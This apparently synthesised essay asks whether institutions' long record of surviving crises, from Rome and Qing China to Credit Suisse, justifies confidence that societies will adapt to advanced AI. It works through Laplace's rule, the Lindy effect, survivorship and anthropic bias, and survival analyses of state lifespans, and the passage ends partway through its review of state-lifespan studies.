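# Institutions that adapted to many crises and then failed at one

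## What does it mean for an institution to survive a crisis, and to fail?

Some states, societies and firms have come through war, famine, plague or financial panic again and again, in a few cases for centuries, and have then ended in a crisis that did not always look much worse than the earlier ones. The western Roman Empire is the best-known example and the Swiss bank Credit Suisse a recent one. Historians, archaeologists and economists mostly study such endings one at a time. As a group they bear on a present question, because people often cite the long record of recovery as a reason to expect that societies will cope with advanced AI, that is, with AI systems able to do most of the work people now do. The reasoning goes like this:

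1. The institutions that people rely on have adapted to every past shock.
2. Advanced AI is another shock.
3. So these institutions will probably adapt to advanced AI.

People who reason this way seldom lay out the steps, but the parts are easy to find in print. *The Future of Human Dignity and Agency Depends Upon Institutional Design*, an essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, states the first premise almost word for word. Its writer worries about how humans will adapt to AI, not whether they will, because "they always do". *Tech Disruptions of the Past Teach Us Such Change Can Be Harmful*, from the same center, takes the step from past to future. It says that societies have built frameworks to limit the harm from new technologies, though often late, and that "This does not change." The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists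 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a related but more careful argument. They expect AI to transform society slowly and institutions to go on shaping its course, though critics dispute whether AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough.

An induction of this kind can be useful without being certain. But the first premise can be true or false depending on how one reads "institutions" and "adapted".

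### The terms

An institution is an organisation or set of enforced rules that outlives the people in it, such as a state, a village order or a bank. The philosopher Seumas Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* (2025), describes such an organisation as a structure of roles that people occupy, each with its own tasks and rules. Using the US Supreme Court as an example, he distinguishes the judges who make up the court from the conditions that keep it in existence, including the public's acceptance of its authority. The court can gradually lose that acceptance while its judges remain in office. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* contrasts two schools of thought that would describe such a case differently. One treats institutions as rules that guide and constrain behaviour, so the court lasts roughly as long as its rules do. The other treats them as equilibria,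 meaning patterns of conduct that nobody gains by abandoning while others keep to them, so the court can cease to exist even if all its rules are still on the books.

A shock is an event or rapid change that an institution must respond to in order to keep working. Davies (2024), in *From Regions to the World*, a comparative essay on historical crises, describes a large one: the volcanic eruption of AD 536, which dimmed the sun for almost two years and lowered global temperatures by up to 2.7 degrees Celsius. Plague followed in 541 and killed, by most estimates, 30 to 40 per cent of the people of the eastern Mediterranean and the Middle East. Two empires took these blows together. The Sassanian Empire, centred on Persia, was gone a little over a century later. That is failure: the loss of an institution's main functions or of its independent existence, whatever happens to the people in it.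 The East Roman Empire lost much of its territory to the same Arab armies and nearly went under, but it kept its capital, its emperor and its taxes, and did not finally end until 1453. That is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock, recover and adapt while keeping the main functions. (Volcanoes and plague were not the whole story. The two empires also fought each other to exhaustion between 602 and 628.)

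Robustness is the ability to keep working through a shock without changing. A bank is robust if it has enough cash to pay every depositor who wants to withdraw, and opens the next morning under the same rules. Adaptation is a change in rules, resources or behaviour that lets an institution keep its main functions after a shock. A bank that runs short of cash adapts if it survives on a loan and holds a bigger reserve from then on. Transformation is a deeper change, in which the institution takes a new form but people and some functions carry on. *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from south-eastern Zimbabwe. Decades of cattle ranching had left the rangeland in poor shape for livestock, and the terms of trade had turned against the ranchers. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, a few wildlife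 conservancies replaced many separate ranches. The fences and cattle were removed, and people went on making a living from the land by managing it collectively for tourism and hunting.

Other writers define these terms differently. Capano and Woo (2016), in *Resilience and robustness in policy design*, call a system robust if it keeps its functions, even when its state changes. Ansell, Sørensen and colleagues, in *Robust Governance in Turbulent Times*, use the word for governments that keep their core functions by adapting and innovating. The narrower sense is more useful for judging a track record, because an institution that came through a shock unchanged has shown strength or luck, but not an ability to adapt.

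The term "resilience" is harder to use. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which proposes indicators of how well a country could withstand AI-related harms, notes that researchers use the word for a capacity, a process and an outcome. The historical record consists of outcomes, but the inference about AI depends on a capacity, something the institution still has and can use again. If the only evidence that a state was resilient is that it recovered, its resilience cannot also explain the recovery. Capano and Woo similarly complain that the concept identifies persistence but not its causes. For each recovery, we therefore need to identify what the institution drew on (taxes, loyal troops, trust, outside help) and whether it still had this when the next shock came.

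### Shocks from outside and crises from within

Davies uses "crisis" only for an episode in which a system breaks down or nearly does. An emergency is an extreme case of the kind of event the system exists to handle, and it becomes a crisis only if the institutions cannot cope.

Some crises come wholly from outside. Davies's main example is the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, which neither side foresaw. Invasion and epidemics brought terminal crises to societies across the continent. Other crises build up within. In Davies's account, the institutions of the Roman Republic had been decaying since at least the Gracchi, the reforming brothers of the late second century BC, and if Julius Caesar had not brought the Republic down, some other ambitious general would have. A bad summer and autumn set off the European famine of 1315 to 1317, but the weather was less extreme than it had been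 after 536. Population had been pressing against the limits of land and farming methods for decades, grain yields were falling, and landowners were demanding more from their peasants, so there was no slack left. In 1347 the Black Death, a shock from outside, reached a society already in crisis and killed about 40 per cent of the population in four years.

Deciding which kind a case belongs to means asking whether the breakdown would have happened without the triggering event. Nobody can rerun the first century BC without Caesar, and Davies concedes that historians argue about such questions endlessly.

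Walker and colleagues picture all the possible states of a system as a surface with hollows in it, and the system's present state as a ball that tends to stay in one hollow. For a rangeland, each point on the surface is a particular mix of grass, shrubs and livestock. The hollow's width, which they call latitude, is how far the system can shift and still recover. They call the hollow's steepness resistance, and the ball's closeness to the rim precariousness. The influence of larger and smaller systems is called panarchy. A shock from outside pushes the ball. A slow build-up reshapes the surface, so that the hollow shrinks around a ball that has hardly moved, and a push that once did no harm now sends it over the rim. Lakes can change in this way. As farmers spread fertiliser and manure, phosphorus builds up in the surrounding soils, and the hollow for clear water shrinks until it nearly disappears.

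For an empire or a bank, the surface is only a metaphor, because nobody has measured one. It still shows why it could be wrong to infer safety from a track record, because past recoveries are evidence about the old surface, which may have since changed.

### Which institution survived?

France has survived many changes of constitution since 1789, under kings, emperors and republics. The fall of the monarchy was a failure of that institution, but a historian of France would record it as a change of government. A Chinese dynasty could also lose the throne while the state carried on, with officials collecting taxes and judging cases for the next ruling house. In *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse, Kemp (2025) argues that all past states have ended, but that most did so without a collapse of the society around them. A review in The Tyee (2025) summarises this as rulers usually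 changing while life goes on.

In *Politics*, Aristotle describes people who refused to honour old contracts after a democracy replaced a tyranny, on the ground that the tyrant had made them and not the state. He argues that a state's identity depends chiefly on its constitution, so the state can change even if its people stay the same, just as the same members can form a tragic chorus and then a different, comic one. He treats whether the new state ought to pay as a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* explains that he meant "constitution" as an organising principle within the community rather than a written document. On his view, then, replacing a king with an elected assembly makes a new state, but a new constitutional text in Paris need not.

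By Aristotle's rule that a state ends when its constitution changes, the French state has ended several times. Judged by its functions, it has mostly survived, since it went on taxing, judging and raising armies through most of those changes. Either rule works if we choose the unit before counting survivals and use the same unit when counting the failure. Otherwise it is easy to credit "China" with every recovery and attribute the failures to individual dynasties. Datasets that date the end of states face the same choice, and their results depend on it.

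People can also confuse a particular institution with its kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on institutions points out, "the institution of government" can mean one government, all governments, or the features they share. Banking has survived every panic so far, even though many banks have failed. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's contributors write about what "humans" and "we" have always managed, which is a claim about the kind, or even the species. Read that way, the first premise is close to true, but it is compatible with the failure of any given court, regulator or government that people might want to rely on while advanced AI arrives.

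### Who loses when an institution fails

An institution, its functions and its people can have different fates. The Inca state is gone, but around 10 million people still speak its language, Quechua. Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360, in a prosperous market town with coins, bathhouses and passing soldiers. If she lived to sixty, she would have ended her life in a Britain without large towns, currency or Roman administrators. An aristocrat in southern France over the same years would have noticed little change except in who collected the taxes.

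Kemp goes further and argues that collapse has often left ordinary people better off. In his view, most past states preyed on their subjects through taxes, conscription and slavery, so their end relieved people of these burdens. He adds that the surviving sources exaggerate the misery, because palaces, tombs and inscriptions come from the small class with the most to lose. When the Old Kingdom of Egypt broke up around 2181 BC, the provincial governor Ankhtifi claimed in his tomb inscription that all Upper Egypt was dying of hunger and people were eating their children. Archaeologists have found signs of drought and conflict but little evidence of mass starvation, and the tombs of people outside the elite became richer and more common.

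Kemp's modern case is Somalia, where rebels overthrew the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre in 1991 and central government disappeared. A decade later maternal deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30 per cent, infant mortality by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent. Most indicators had also improved relative to Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia, which kept their governments. School enrolment and adult literacy got worse. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, adds evidence from skeletons. By the end of the western Roman Empire people were eight centimetres shorter than earlier trends would have predicted, and around the Mediterranean they began to grow taller again only after Rome's decline. Davies reports a milder version of this view from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who argues that by the time a crisis is under way many people welcome a simpler society, even if it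 is less wealthy.

This evidence is uneven. A comparison of Somalia under Barre with Somalia a decade later leaves out the civil war and famine in between, and the people who died in them are missing from the later averages. Height depends on disease as well as food. Crowded towns and busy trade routes spread disease even where diets are improving, so taller skeletons do not by themselves show that people had escaped exploitation. The Egyptian tombs seem to be better evidence, though they reflect wealth and status more than the number of deaths. Kemp grants that collapse can bring displacement, violence and heavy loss of life. The strongest version of the claim, that collapses have usually been good for most people, appears in the summary of his lecture in NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), along with a warning that this is about to change.

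Even if Kemp is only sometimes right, the inference about AI is missing a step. People make this inference to reassure others, but an institution's survival is reassuring only if people do well under it. Walker and colleagues observe that resilience is not always good, and Capano and Woo observe that a full recovery may restore whatever caused the trouble.

### Which cases can test the inference

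A case is a fair test only if the institution had a track record to reason from. It must have survived several separate crises by changing in ways that historians can identify. Otherwise, its survival may reflect robustness or a run of mild shocks rather than adaptation. It must then have failed and left enough evidence to compare the failure with the earlier recoveries.

Barre's Somalia does not qualify because the regime began only in 1969. Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids near the Mississippi, does not qualify either. It grew to between 10,000 and 15,000 people around 1050 to 1100, then lost half of them within fifty years of the first signs of instability. It had no writing, and the Native Americans of the area have no oral traditions about it. Six cases meet the test reasonably well: the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest, the Norse settlements in Greenland, the western Roman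 Empire, Qing China, and the banks Barings and Credit Suisse.

Kemp distrusts close comparison of a few cases. He criticises Jared Diamond's *Collapse* for resting on five historical cases, four of them small, isolated communities. Two of the five, the Greenland Norse and the ancestral Pueblo people (Diamond's "Anasazi"), are also among the six institutions compared here. Kemp himself uses a dataset of more than 300 states. Close comparison can show how a particular means of recovery worked several times and then stopped working, which a table of start and end dates cannot. But Kemp's objection holds for frequency, because six institutions chosen for having failed can't show whether one in a hundred long-lived institutions ends this way or nearly all of them do.

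## What does a long record of survival tell us about the next shock?

An institution that has survived ten crises may be very tough, or it may be nearly worn out. A friend once asked the economist Noah Smith whether two centuries of wars and depressions had shown American democracy to be especially resilient. In the Noahpinion post *Does America's survival mean that it's a resilient country?* (2014), Smith compared this to asking whether a wall that has withstood 200 cannonballs is sturdier than one that has withstood two. His answer about America was "Maybe", because it depends on what makes countries collapse.

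Smith sketched three possibilities: every shock might carry the same unknown chance of collapse, a country might survive only a limited number of shocks, or its strengths might go out of date. Two other possibilities are that the next shock is of a new kind or that it is bigger than any before. Each of these five assumptions leads to a different forecast from the same record of ten survivals. The figures that follow are illustrations, not estimates for any real institution.

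### A fixed but unknown chance of failure

Suppose every shock has the same unknown chance of destroying the institution. Each survival is then some evidence that the chance is low. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed how to turn such evidence into a probability. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), the English translation of his 1814 work, gives a simple example. An urn holds two balls, each of which may be black or white. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. The chance of this is 1 if both balls are white and 1/4 if only one is. Laplace treats the two cases as equally likely at the outset, so after the draws their probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. The chance that a third draw is white is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

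An institution's chance of failing, p, could be anything from 0 to 1. If all these values are equally plausible to begin with (a "uniform prior"), the method is the same. An institution with chance p survives n shocks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n survivals each value of p gets that much weight, and the average becomes

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

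Laplace's rule of succession, applied to an unbroken run of survivals, puts the chance of failure at the next shock at 1/2 before the institution has faced any, and at 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, after it has survived ten. The estimate falls even though the institution has not become any stronger.

An institution whose true chance of failing at each shock is 1 in 12 has only a 1.3 per cent chance of surviving fifty more. The model is therefore consistent with the fall of Egypt, Rome and Byzantium after long survival, which a reader of Smith's post raised as an objection.

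The uniform prior is pessimistic, since it implies that half of all institutions fail at their first shock. A prior proportional to (1 − p)⁸ gives an average failure probability of 10 per cent at the start and 5 per cent after ten survivals. With a record this short, the estimate still depends a good deal on the choice of prior.

Laplace also applied his rule to the sunrise. Assuming five thousand years of history, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what makes it rise. Counting past successes suits people who know nothing about the mechanism. Historians usually know something about how an institution recovered, and they should use that knowledge when they estimate its chances of surviving the next shock.

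### A limited stock of strength

Smith's second model gives a country a fixed number of "hit points", and each shock uses one up. Suppose the fatal shock is equally likely to be any of the first 20. The first shock then has a 5 per cent chance of being fatal. If the country survives ten shocks, only ten possibilities remain, so the chance that the next one is fatal rises to 10 per cent. After fifteen it is 20 per cent, and after nineteen the next shock is certain to be fatal.

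This case is confusing because the institution looks tougher with each shock it survives. At the outset, the best estimate is that the fatal shock will be number 10.5. After ten survivals, the estimate is 15.5. It has risen by only five over ten shocks, so the expected number of shocks still to come, counting the fatal one, has fallen from 10.5 to 5.5. An institution might weaken in this way if it responded to every crisis with new rules and offices that later hindered it.

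The rising danger comes from the assumption that no institution can survive more than 20 shocks. Smith notes that the result depends on what one believes about the stock beforehand, and some beliefs remove the rise completely. Suppose there is no upper limit, and the chance that the stock outlasts n shocks is 1/(n + 1). Then the chance that the next shock is fatal after n survivals is 1/(n + 2), as in Laplace's rule. An institution that is using up its strength and one with a constant chance of failure would then have the same forecast at every step, so no count of survivals could tell us which of the two we were looking at.

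### Old skills and new kinds of shock

An institution's strength may also stay the same while its problems change. Smith describes the Qing dynasty as very good at subduing southern China while conquering the horse nomads of Central Asia, but unable to cope with industrialisation and seafaring empires. He calls this "old age". He writes that the chance of collapse is "a decreasing function of time", but this must be a slip, because his argument only works if the chance rises.

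If an institution has a 1 per cent chance of failing at its first shock, and that chance rises by one percentage point with each later shock, it has a 57 per cent chance of surviving the first ten. A clean record at that point would therefore be unsurprising, but the eleventh shock has an 11 per cent chance of destroying it. If it survives twenty, the chance of failure at the next is 21 per cent. Laplace's rule, which lowers the estimated risk after each survival, gives 4.5 per cent.

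Change can also come all at once. Laplace remarks that if somebody swaps the coin before every throw, earlier throws shed no light on the next one and it would be absurd to take account of them. A real case will usually be less extreme. Suppose that the next shock is of a familiar kind with probability 0.8 and of a new kind with probability 0.2, and that new kinds are fatal half the time. Then ten survivals of familiar shocks give

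0.8 × 8.3% + 0.2 × 50% = 16.7%,

which is double the figure from Laplace's rule alone. A longer record hardly helps. After a hundred survivals the chance is still 10.8 per cent, and it can never go below 10 per cent, because experience with familiar shocks doesn't touch the part of the risk that comes from new ones.

A defender of the institution can reasonably reply that every familiar kind of shock was once new. If three of the ten earlier shocks were new at the time, the institution also has a short record of surviving new shocks. Applying Laplace's rule separately to the three new shocks and the seven familiar ones gives failure chances of 1/5 and 1/9, and the overall chance of failure falls from 16.7 to 12.9 per cent. The strength of this reply depends on whether new shocks have anything in common besides being new. A state that borrowed foreign weapons to survive an unfamiliar enemy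 has shown that it can learn from enemies, but that may be little use against a disease. Smith himself suspects that the Industrial Revolution changed the nature of the shocks that hit nations. It came late in the historical record, so most of the recoveries people can cite predate it.

### Shocks above a certain size

A sea wall keeps out every flood lower than its top. Suppose a wall has held against ten floods. If flood heights are independent draws from the same distribution, the next flood is as likely as each of the past ten to be the highest of the eleven. It therefore sets a record with probability 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. After n floods, the probability is 1/(n + 1). The wall will hold if the next flood sets no record, because it has already held against a higher one, and even a record flood may be lower than the top. The risk that the next flood overtops the wall is therefore at most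 9.1 per cent.

This result holds for any distribution of flood heights, as long as no two heights are exactly equal. But it doesn't show how far the next record will exceed the last. In some distributions, very large floods are fairly common. If the chance of a flood higher than h is proportional to 1/h, half of all record floods are at least twice as high as the previous record. Raising the wall slightly after each close call would then be poor protection.

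The calculation also fails if the wall wears away, if floods come in clusters, or if the sea is rising. It is harder still to apply to states and banks, because their shocks have no common scale. One can compare two bank runs by the share of deposits withdrawn, but it is much harder to say whether a plague was bigger than an invasion. Without a ranking, one cannot identify the largest shock so far or tell whether a new one exceeds it.

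### Survivors chosen after the fact

All five calculations take the institution as given. In practice people choose their examples, and they often choose them because they lasted.

If 1,024 institutions each have an even chance of failing at every shock, on average 512 survive the first shock, 256 the second, and one the tenth. A historian who finds this one will see ten recoveries in a row and may well look for an explanation for its success. By Laplace's rule, its chance of failing at the next shock would be 8.3 per cent, but the real chance is still 50 per cent. The mistake is easy to see once the failures are included. On average, the institutions in the whole group face a shock 2,046 times and fail 1,023 times, which is half.

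However, a long record is not always worthless. Suppose instead that half of the 1,024 institutions have a 50 per cent chance of failing at each shock, and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. About 179 survive ten shocks, and on average fewer than one of those is from the fragile half. The chance that a random survivor fails at the next shock is then 10.1 per cent, against 30 per cent for a random institution at the start. The survivors are sturdier because the shocks removed the weak institutions, and not because any institution learned anything.

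How the examples were picked therefore matters a lot. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) describes a researcher, David, who looks for ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. That is no evidence for the diet, since David would probably have found ten such people even if the diet were bad for them. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Citing Rome or imperial China as proof that institutions adapt is like citing David's centenarians, because both were chosen for having survived. A better study would list, say, every state that existed in a certain year and follow all of them, including those now forgotten.

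### Failures that nobody could record

Some failures could not appear in any record, because they would kill everyone who could record them. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) points out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes the resulting asymmetry between past and future, in which a catastrophe of this size could still happen even though nobody could find traces of one in their own past.

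Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who use history to estimate the risk of disasters that could kill everyone will put it too low. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. People are alive afterwards if there was no eruption (probability 0.5) or if there was one and they survived it (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). So among worlds that still have people, only 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. For events that would certainly kill everyone, the ratio of the true chance to the historical estimate becomes infinite, and the paper concludes that historical estimates of such events deserve no confidence at all.

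Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Suppose that people look back over many periods and find eruptions in 1 out of 11. The correction would multiply this by 5.5, making the real chance 50 per cent. At that rate, their world would have had about a 1-in-156,000 chance of lasting even twenty periods, compared with 18 per cent if the real chance were 1 in 11. Their survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that it exactly cancels the correction. He also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. Unlike the people on Earth, the Martian could have seen it die, but both have the same evidence about eruptions and should reach the same estimate.

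This seems right to me about the eruption example, though there is still a small dispute over how people should reason from the fact that they exist. In the comments on Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about the paper, Trammell compares a long run without extinction to a long run without rain, and argues that both should lower the estimated risk in the same way. Finnveden replies that under one theory of such reasoning, a trace of the effect remains if there are several inhabited planets. In his example, survival lowers the probability of the high-risk hypothesis from 50 per cent to 38.5 per cent under that theory, and to 35.7 per cent under its main rival.

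The risk that no one survives to record a failure matters very little for these institutions. Plenty of people outlived the western Roman Empire and wrote about its fall, and people outlive failed banks too. Ćirković and colleagues were concerned with asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, which could kill every observer. Ordinary survivorship bias is a much bigger problem for historians, because institutions that failed early left fewer archives and fewer admirers.

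The point bears on advanced AI if one thinks AI could kill everyone, and Ćirković and colleagues include it in their list of man-made threats to human existence. No earlier technology of this kind has wiped out humanity, but that tells us little because the threat is new, not because worlds that ended have no observers. As Thomas says, there is little evidence when a catastrophe would come from a new development, and a threat that has only just appeared has no past rate to estimate.

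### The Lindy effect

People who trust old institutions sometimes appeal to the Lindy effect, the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have more time ahead of them. The essayist Nassim Taleb, who popularized the idea, expects a book that has been in print for forty years to stay in print for another forty. If it survives ten more years, he expects another fifty.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) separates several claims called by that name. The broad claim is that expected remaining life increases with age. Two narrower claims, which can't both be true, are that the mean remaining life equals present age and that the median does. The chance of reaching three times the present age is 1 in 3 under the median version but only 1 in 9 under the mean version.

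An obvious cause would be a hazard rate that falls with age. (The hazard rate is the chance that something ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now.) But Ord shows that the effect also appears when the hazard rate never changes, as long as nobody knows what it is. If the rate k could equally well be anything between 0 and some maximum K, the overall chance of lasting until time t is the average of e^(−kt) over all those values:

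S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

For large t, this is close to 1/(Kt), so the chance of surviving to age t halves each time t doubles. This is the median version of the Lindy effect, and it is Laplace's rule with time in place of separate shocks. By Laplace's rule, an institution that has survived ten shocks has a 52 per cent chance of surviving ten more.

Old things might last longer for at least three reasons. They may have learned from past stress, weaker ones may have dropped out, or we may have gained information about a thing that hasn't changed. Only learning is adaptation in the sense that the argument about AI needs. We can't tell from a long life alone which reason applies.

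Ord also shows that the effect can hold even for things that are getting weaker. If the hazard rate grows in proportion to age, or to any fixed power of age, and its scale is completely unknown, expected remaining life still increases with age. An observer may therefore be right to raise their estimate of an institution's remaining life each year, even as the institution decays.

The effect disappears if the hazard rate is constant and known, as it is for a radioactive atom with a measured half-life. It fades over time if we are sure that the hazard is above some minimum, and it disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for people in later life. The first two cases are quite likely to matter for institutions, since anyone who believes that every state runs at least a small yearly risk of conquest or revolution has already set a minimum. Data on how long states have lasted can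 show whether their hazard rises or falls with age.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a related rule. He argued that we probably aren't seeing a thing at a special moment in its life, so the chance that its remaining life is at least Y times its current age is 1/(1 + Y). In 2014 the United States was 238 years old. Gott's rule would give it an even chance of lasting at least another 238 years, and a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 6 and 9,282 more, which is too wide a range to help anyone plan.

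Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's derivation is also wrong. In a large group of dogs picked without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives. But once we know a particular dog's age, its chance of living to twice that age depends on how long dogs live, so an old dog need not have an even chance. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs were dead.

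According to Caves, the rule is reasonable only for something with no time scale that we can identify, and human institutions usually have some. For example, a dynasty depends on a supply of competent heirs, and a bank's loans fall due on known dates. Knowing such things does not necessarily make age irrelevant. Caves's earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age: A Critical Assessment*, includes a model of a journal whose death rate falls with age but which also has a typical lifetime. Smith, who was less patient with the Lindy effect, wrote that he hoped Taleb had not used it to pick stocks, because that would be the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a lucky streak is bound to continue.

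### Telling the models apart

The number of shocks an institution has survived is weak evidence about whether its chance of failure is constant or its strength is running out. Take two institutions that both have a 5 per cent chance of failing at the first shock. One has a constant but unknown chance of failure, p, with a prior proportional to (1 − p)¹⁸. The other has a limited stock of strength and is equally likely to fail at each of the first 20 shocks. The first has a 66 per cent chance of surviving ten shocks and the second has a 50 per cent chance, so ten survivals favour the constant chance by only 1.3 to 1. But the chance of failing at the eleventh shock is then 3.3 per cent for the first institution and 10 per cent for the second. An institution with limited strength would probably fail before the number of survivals could show which model is true.

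Other facts can do better, because the models differ in what we should find when we look at the recoveries themselves.

| How survival works | Chance that the next shock is fatal, after 10 survivals | After 15 | What we should expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, unknown chance | 8.3% | 5.9% | Recoveries cost about the same each time |
| Limited stock, at most 20 shocks | 10% | 20% | Each recovery uses up something that does not come back |
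| Changing world, one point more per shock | 11% | 16% | Methods that used to work well work less well |
| New kind of shock, probability 0.2 | 16.7% | 14.7% | The next threat gets around the earlier remedies |
| Size threshold | at most 9.1% | at most 6.3% | Smaller shocks do no lasting harm |

The most useful of these facts is probably what each recovery used up and whether it was replaced. A state that pays for every war by selling land, and never gets the land back, has less to sell when the next war comes, so its past victories are a bad sign. They are more reassuring if its treasury is full again ten years after each war. It also matters how close the institution came to failing each time, and whether it saved itself or others rescued it, because a rescuer may not be there next time.

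New kinds of shock are the hardest to judge, because past recoveries can't show what a new threat will do. But if an institution has always survived by raising taxes and hiring soldiers, we can ask whether it could still do either under the new threat.

Finally, it helps to know how similar institutions did in the same shocks. If most of them failed, the survivor was either unusually strong or unusually lucky, and its accounts, army or depositors may show which. Caves makes a similar point about forecasting in general, that current information about how something is doing is usually more useful than a careful estimate based on its age.

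## Do states and populations become safer or more fragile with age and experience?

Historians know roughly when several hundred states began and ended, and these dates allow a more direct test than a count of survived crises. A long life would be a good sign, whatever caused it, if old states ended less often than young ones, and a warning if they ended more often. The test requires the hazard rate at each age. For the second century of life, for example, this is, of the states that reached age 100, the share that ended before age 200.

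### What a flat, rising or falling hazard would mean

In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Harper uses animals to illustrate three ways the risk of death can change with age. For humans it rises, since few die in youth and many in old age. For house sparrows it stays about the same. For clams it falls, because nearly all their eggs perish but the few that reach adulthood have good prospects. Old states would be safer than young ones if states were like clams, and more fragile if they were like humans. If they were like sparrows, a state's age wouldn't help us predict its risk.

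Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. A reign therefore had about a 6.7 per cent chance of ending in any given year. An emperor who had ruled for twenty years was as likely to last another ten as one who had just taken the throne, even though emperors aged.

If the hazard, or failure rate, is a constant λ per year, the share of states that survive to age t is e^(−λt). The average life is 1/λ, the standard deviation equals the average, and half of the states are gone after 0.69/λ years. On a logarithmic scale, the number of survivors falls in a straight line. The line steepens with age if the hazard is rising and flattens if it is falling. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African polities, describes a U-shaped failure rate in some countries, which is high in the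 unsettled early period, then steady, then higher again as the government loses legitimacy.

### Empires that ended at a constant rate

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) used dates that Rein Taagepera had compiled in the 1970s for 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. The empires lasted 220 years on average, and a constant hazard model fitted their lifespans well. Under that model, an empire has about a 0.45 per cent chance of ending each year, whether it is 20 years old or 200.

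The fit is worse among the youngest empires. Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the list, and only one empire on it, the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia, lasted less than fifty years. A constant hazard with an average life of 220 years predicts about eight. Either young empires were safer, or the list tended to omit short-lived ones. The list is also a poor guide to the risks young empires face because it dates each empire from its "adulthood". For Rome that is about the year 0, which appears to exclude its centuries of growth under the Republic.

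Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires from the past five thousand years, including some that lasted only a few years, such as the Third Reich and Zenobia's Palmyra. The empires lasted 298 years on average, with a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210, close to the median of 207 that a constant hazard predicts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the predicted curve, gave a p-value of 0.71, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap at least this large. As Ciliberti notes, the test found no evidence against a constant hazard, but this does not prove that the hazard was constant. He also estimated the curve's average from the same data, which makes the test easier to pass, though the fit is close enough that a stricter version would probably give the same result.

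Harper's own analysis used 87 civilisations from an earlier list by Luke Kemp, which lasted between 14 and 1,150 years. He too concludes that the hazard was constant, at about 0.35 per cent a year, and notes that Anders Sandberg found in 2023 that civilisations do not age. (Harper gives a half-life of about 82 years, which must be a slip, since a hazard of 0.35 per cent implies 198.) But his fitted curve, which projects the later losses backwards, starts from about 107 civilisations when the list has only 87. This suggests that fewer ended in their first decades than a constant hazard predicts. The curve is rough with so few points, but it is off in the same direction as Arbesman's.

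If states faced a constant hazard, the Lindy effect would not apply to them. With an average life of 298 years, an empire that had lasted six centuries could expect about 298 more, as could a new one. States could still learn under a constant hazard. A state may improve its army and tax system throughout its life and be no safer at the end because its rivals have improved theirs too, an example of the "Red Queen" effect that Ciliberti mentions.

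A flat hazard would be slightly odd, because the early loss of fragile states should make the hazard of the whole group fall with age. If it stays flat, either the states differed little in fragility, or the survivors weakened at about the rate needed to offset the loss of the weak ones. Dates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### A risk that rises for two centuries

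Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about young states in the largest study, *The vulnerability of aging states*. They applied survival analysis, the method medical researchers use to study the risk of death, to hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries, then stayed about level. Curry (2024), in *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, quotes their conclusion that new states seem to have "some benefit of youth", which then fades.

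The main sample came from a dataset called MOROS (for "mortality of states") and covered 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800. Kemp, a co-author of the study, describes two checks in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team found the same pattern in 291 polities from Seshat, a historical databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. The pattern also persisted when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families run out of heirs or fight over the succession. Where historians disagreed about when a state began or ended, the team used both the earliest and the latest credible dates.

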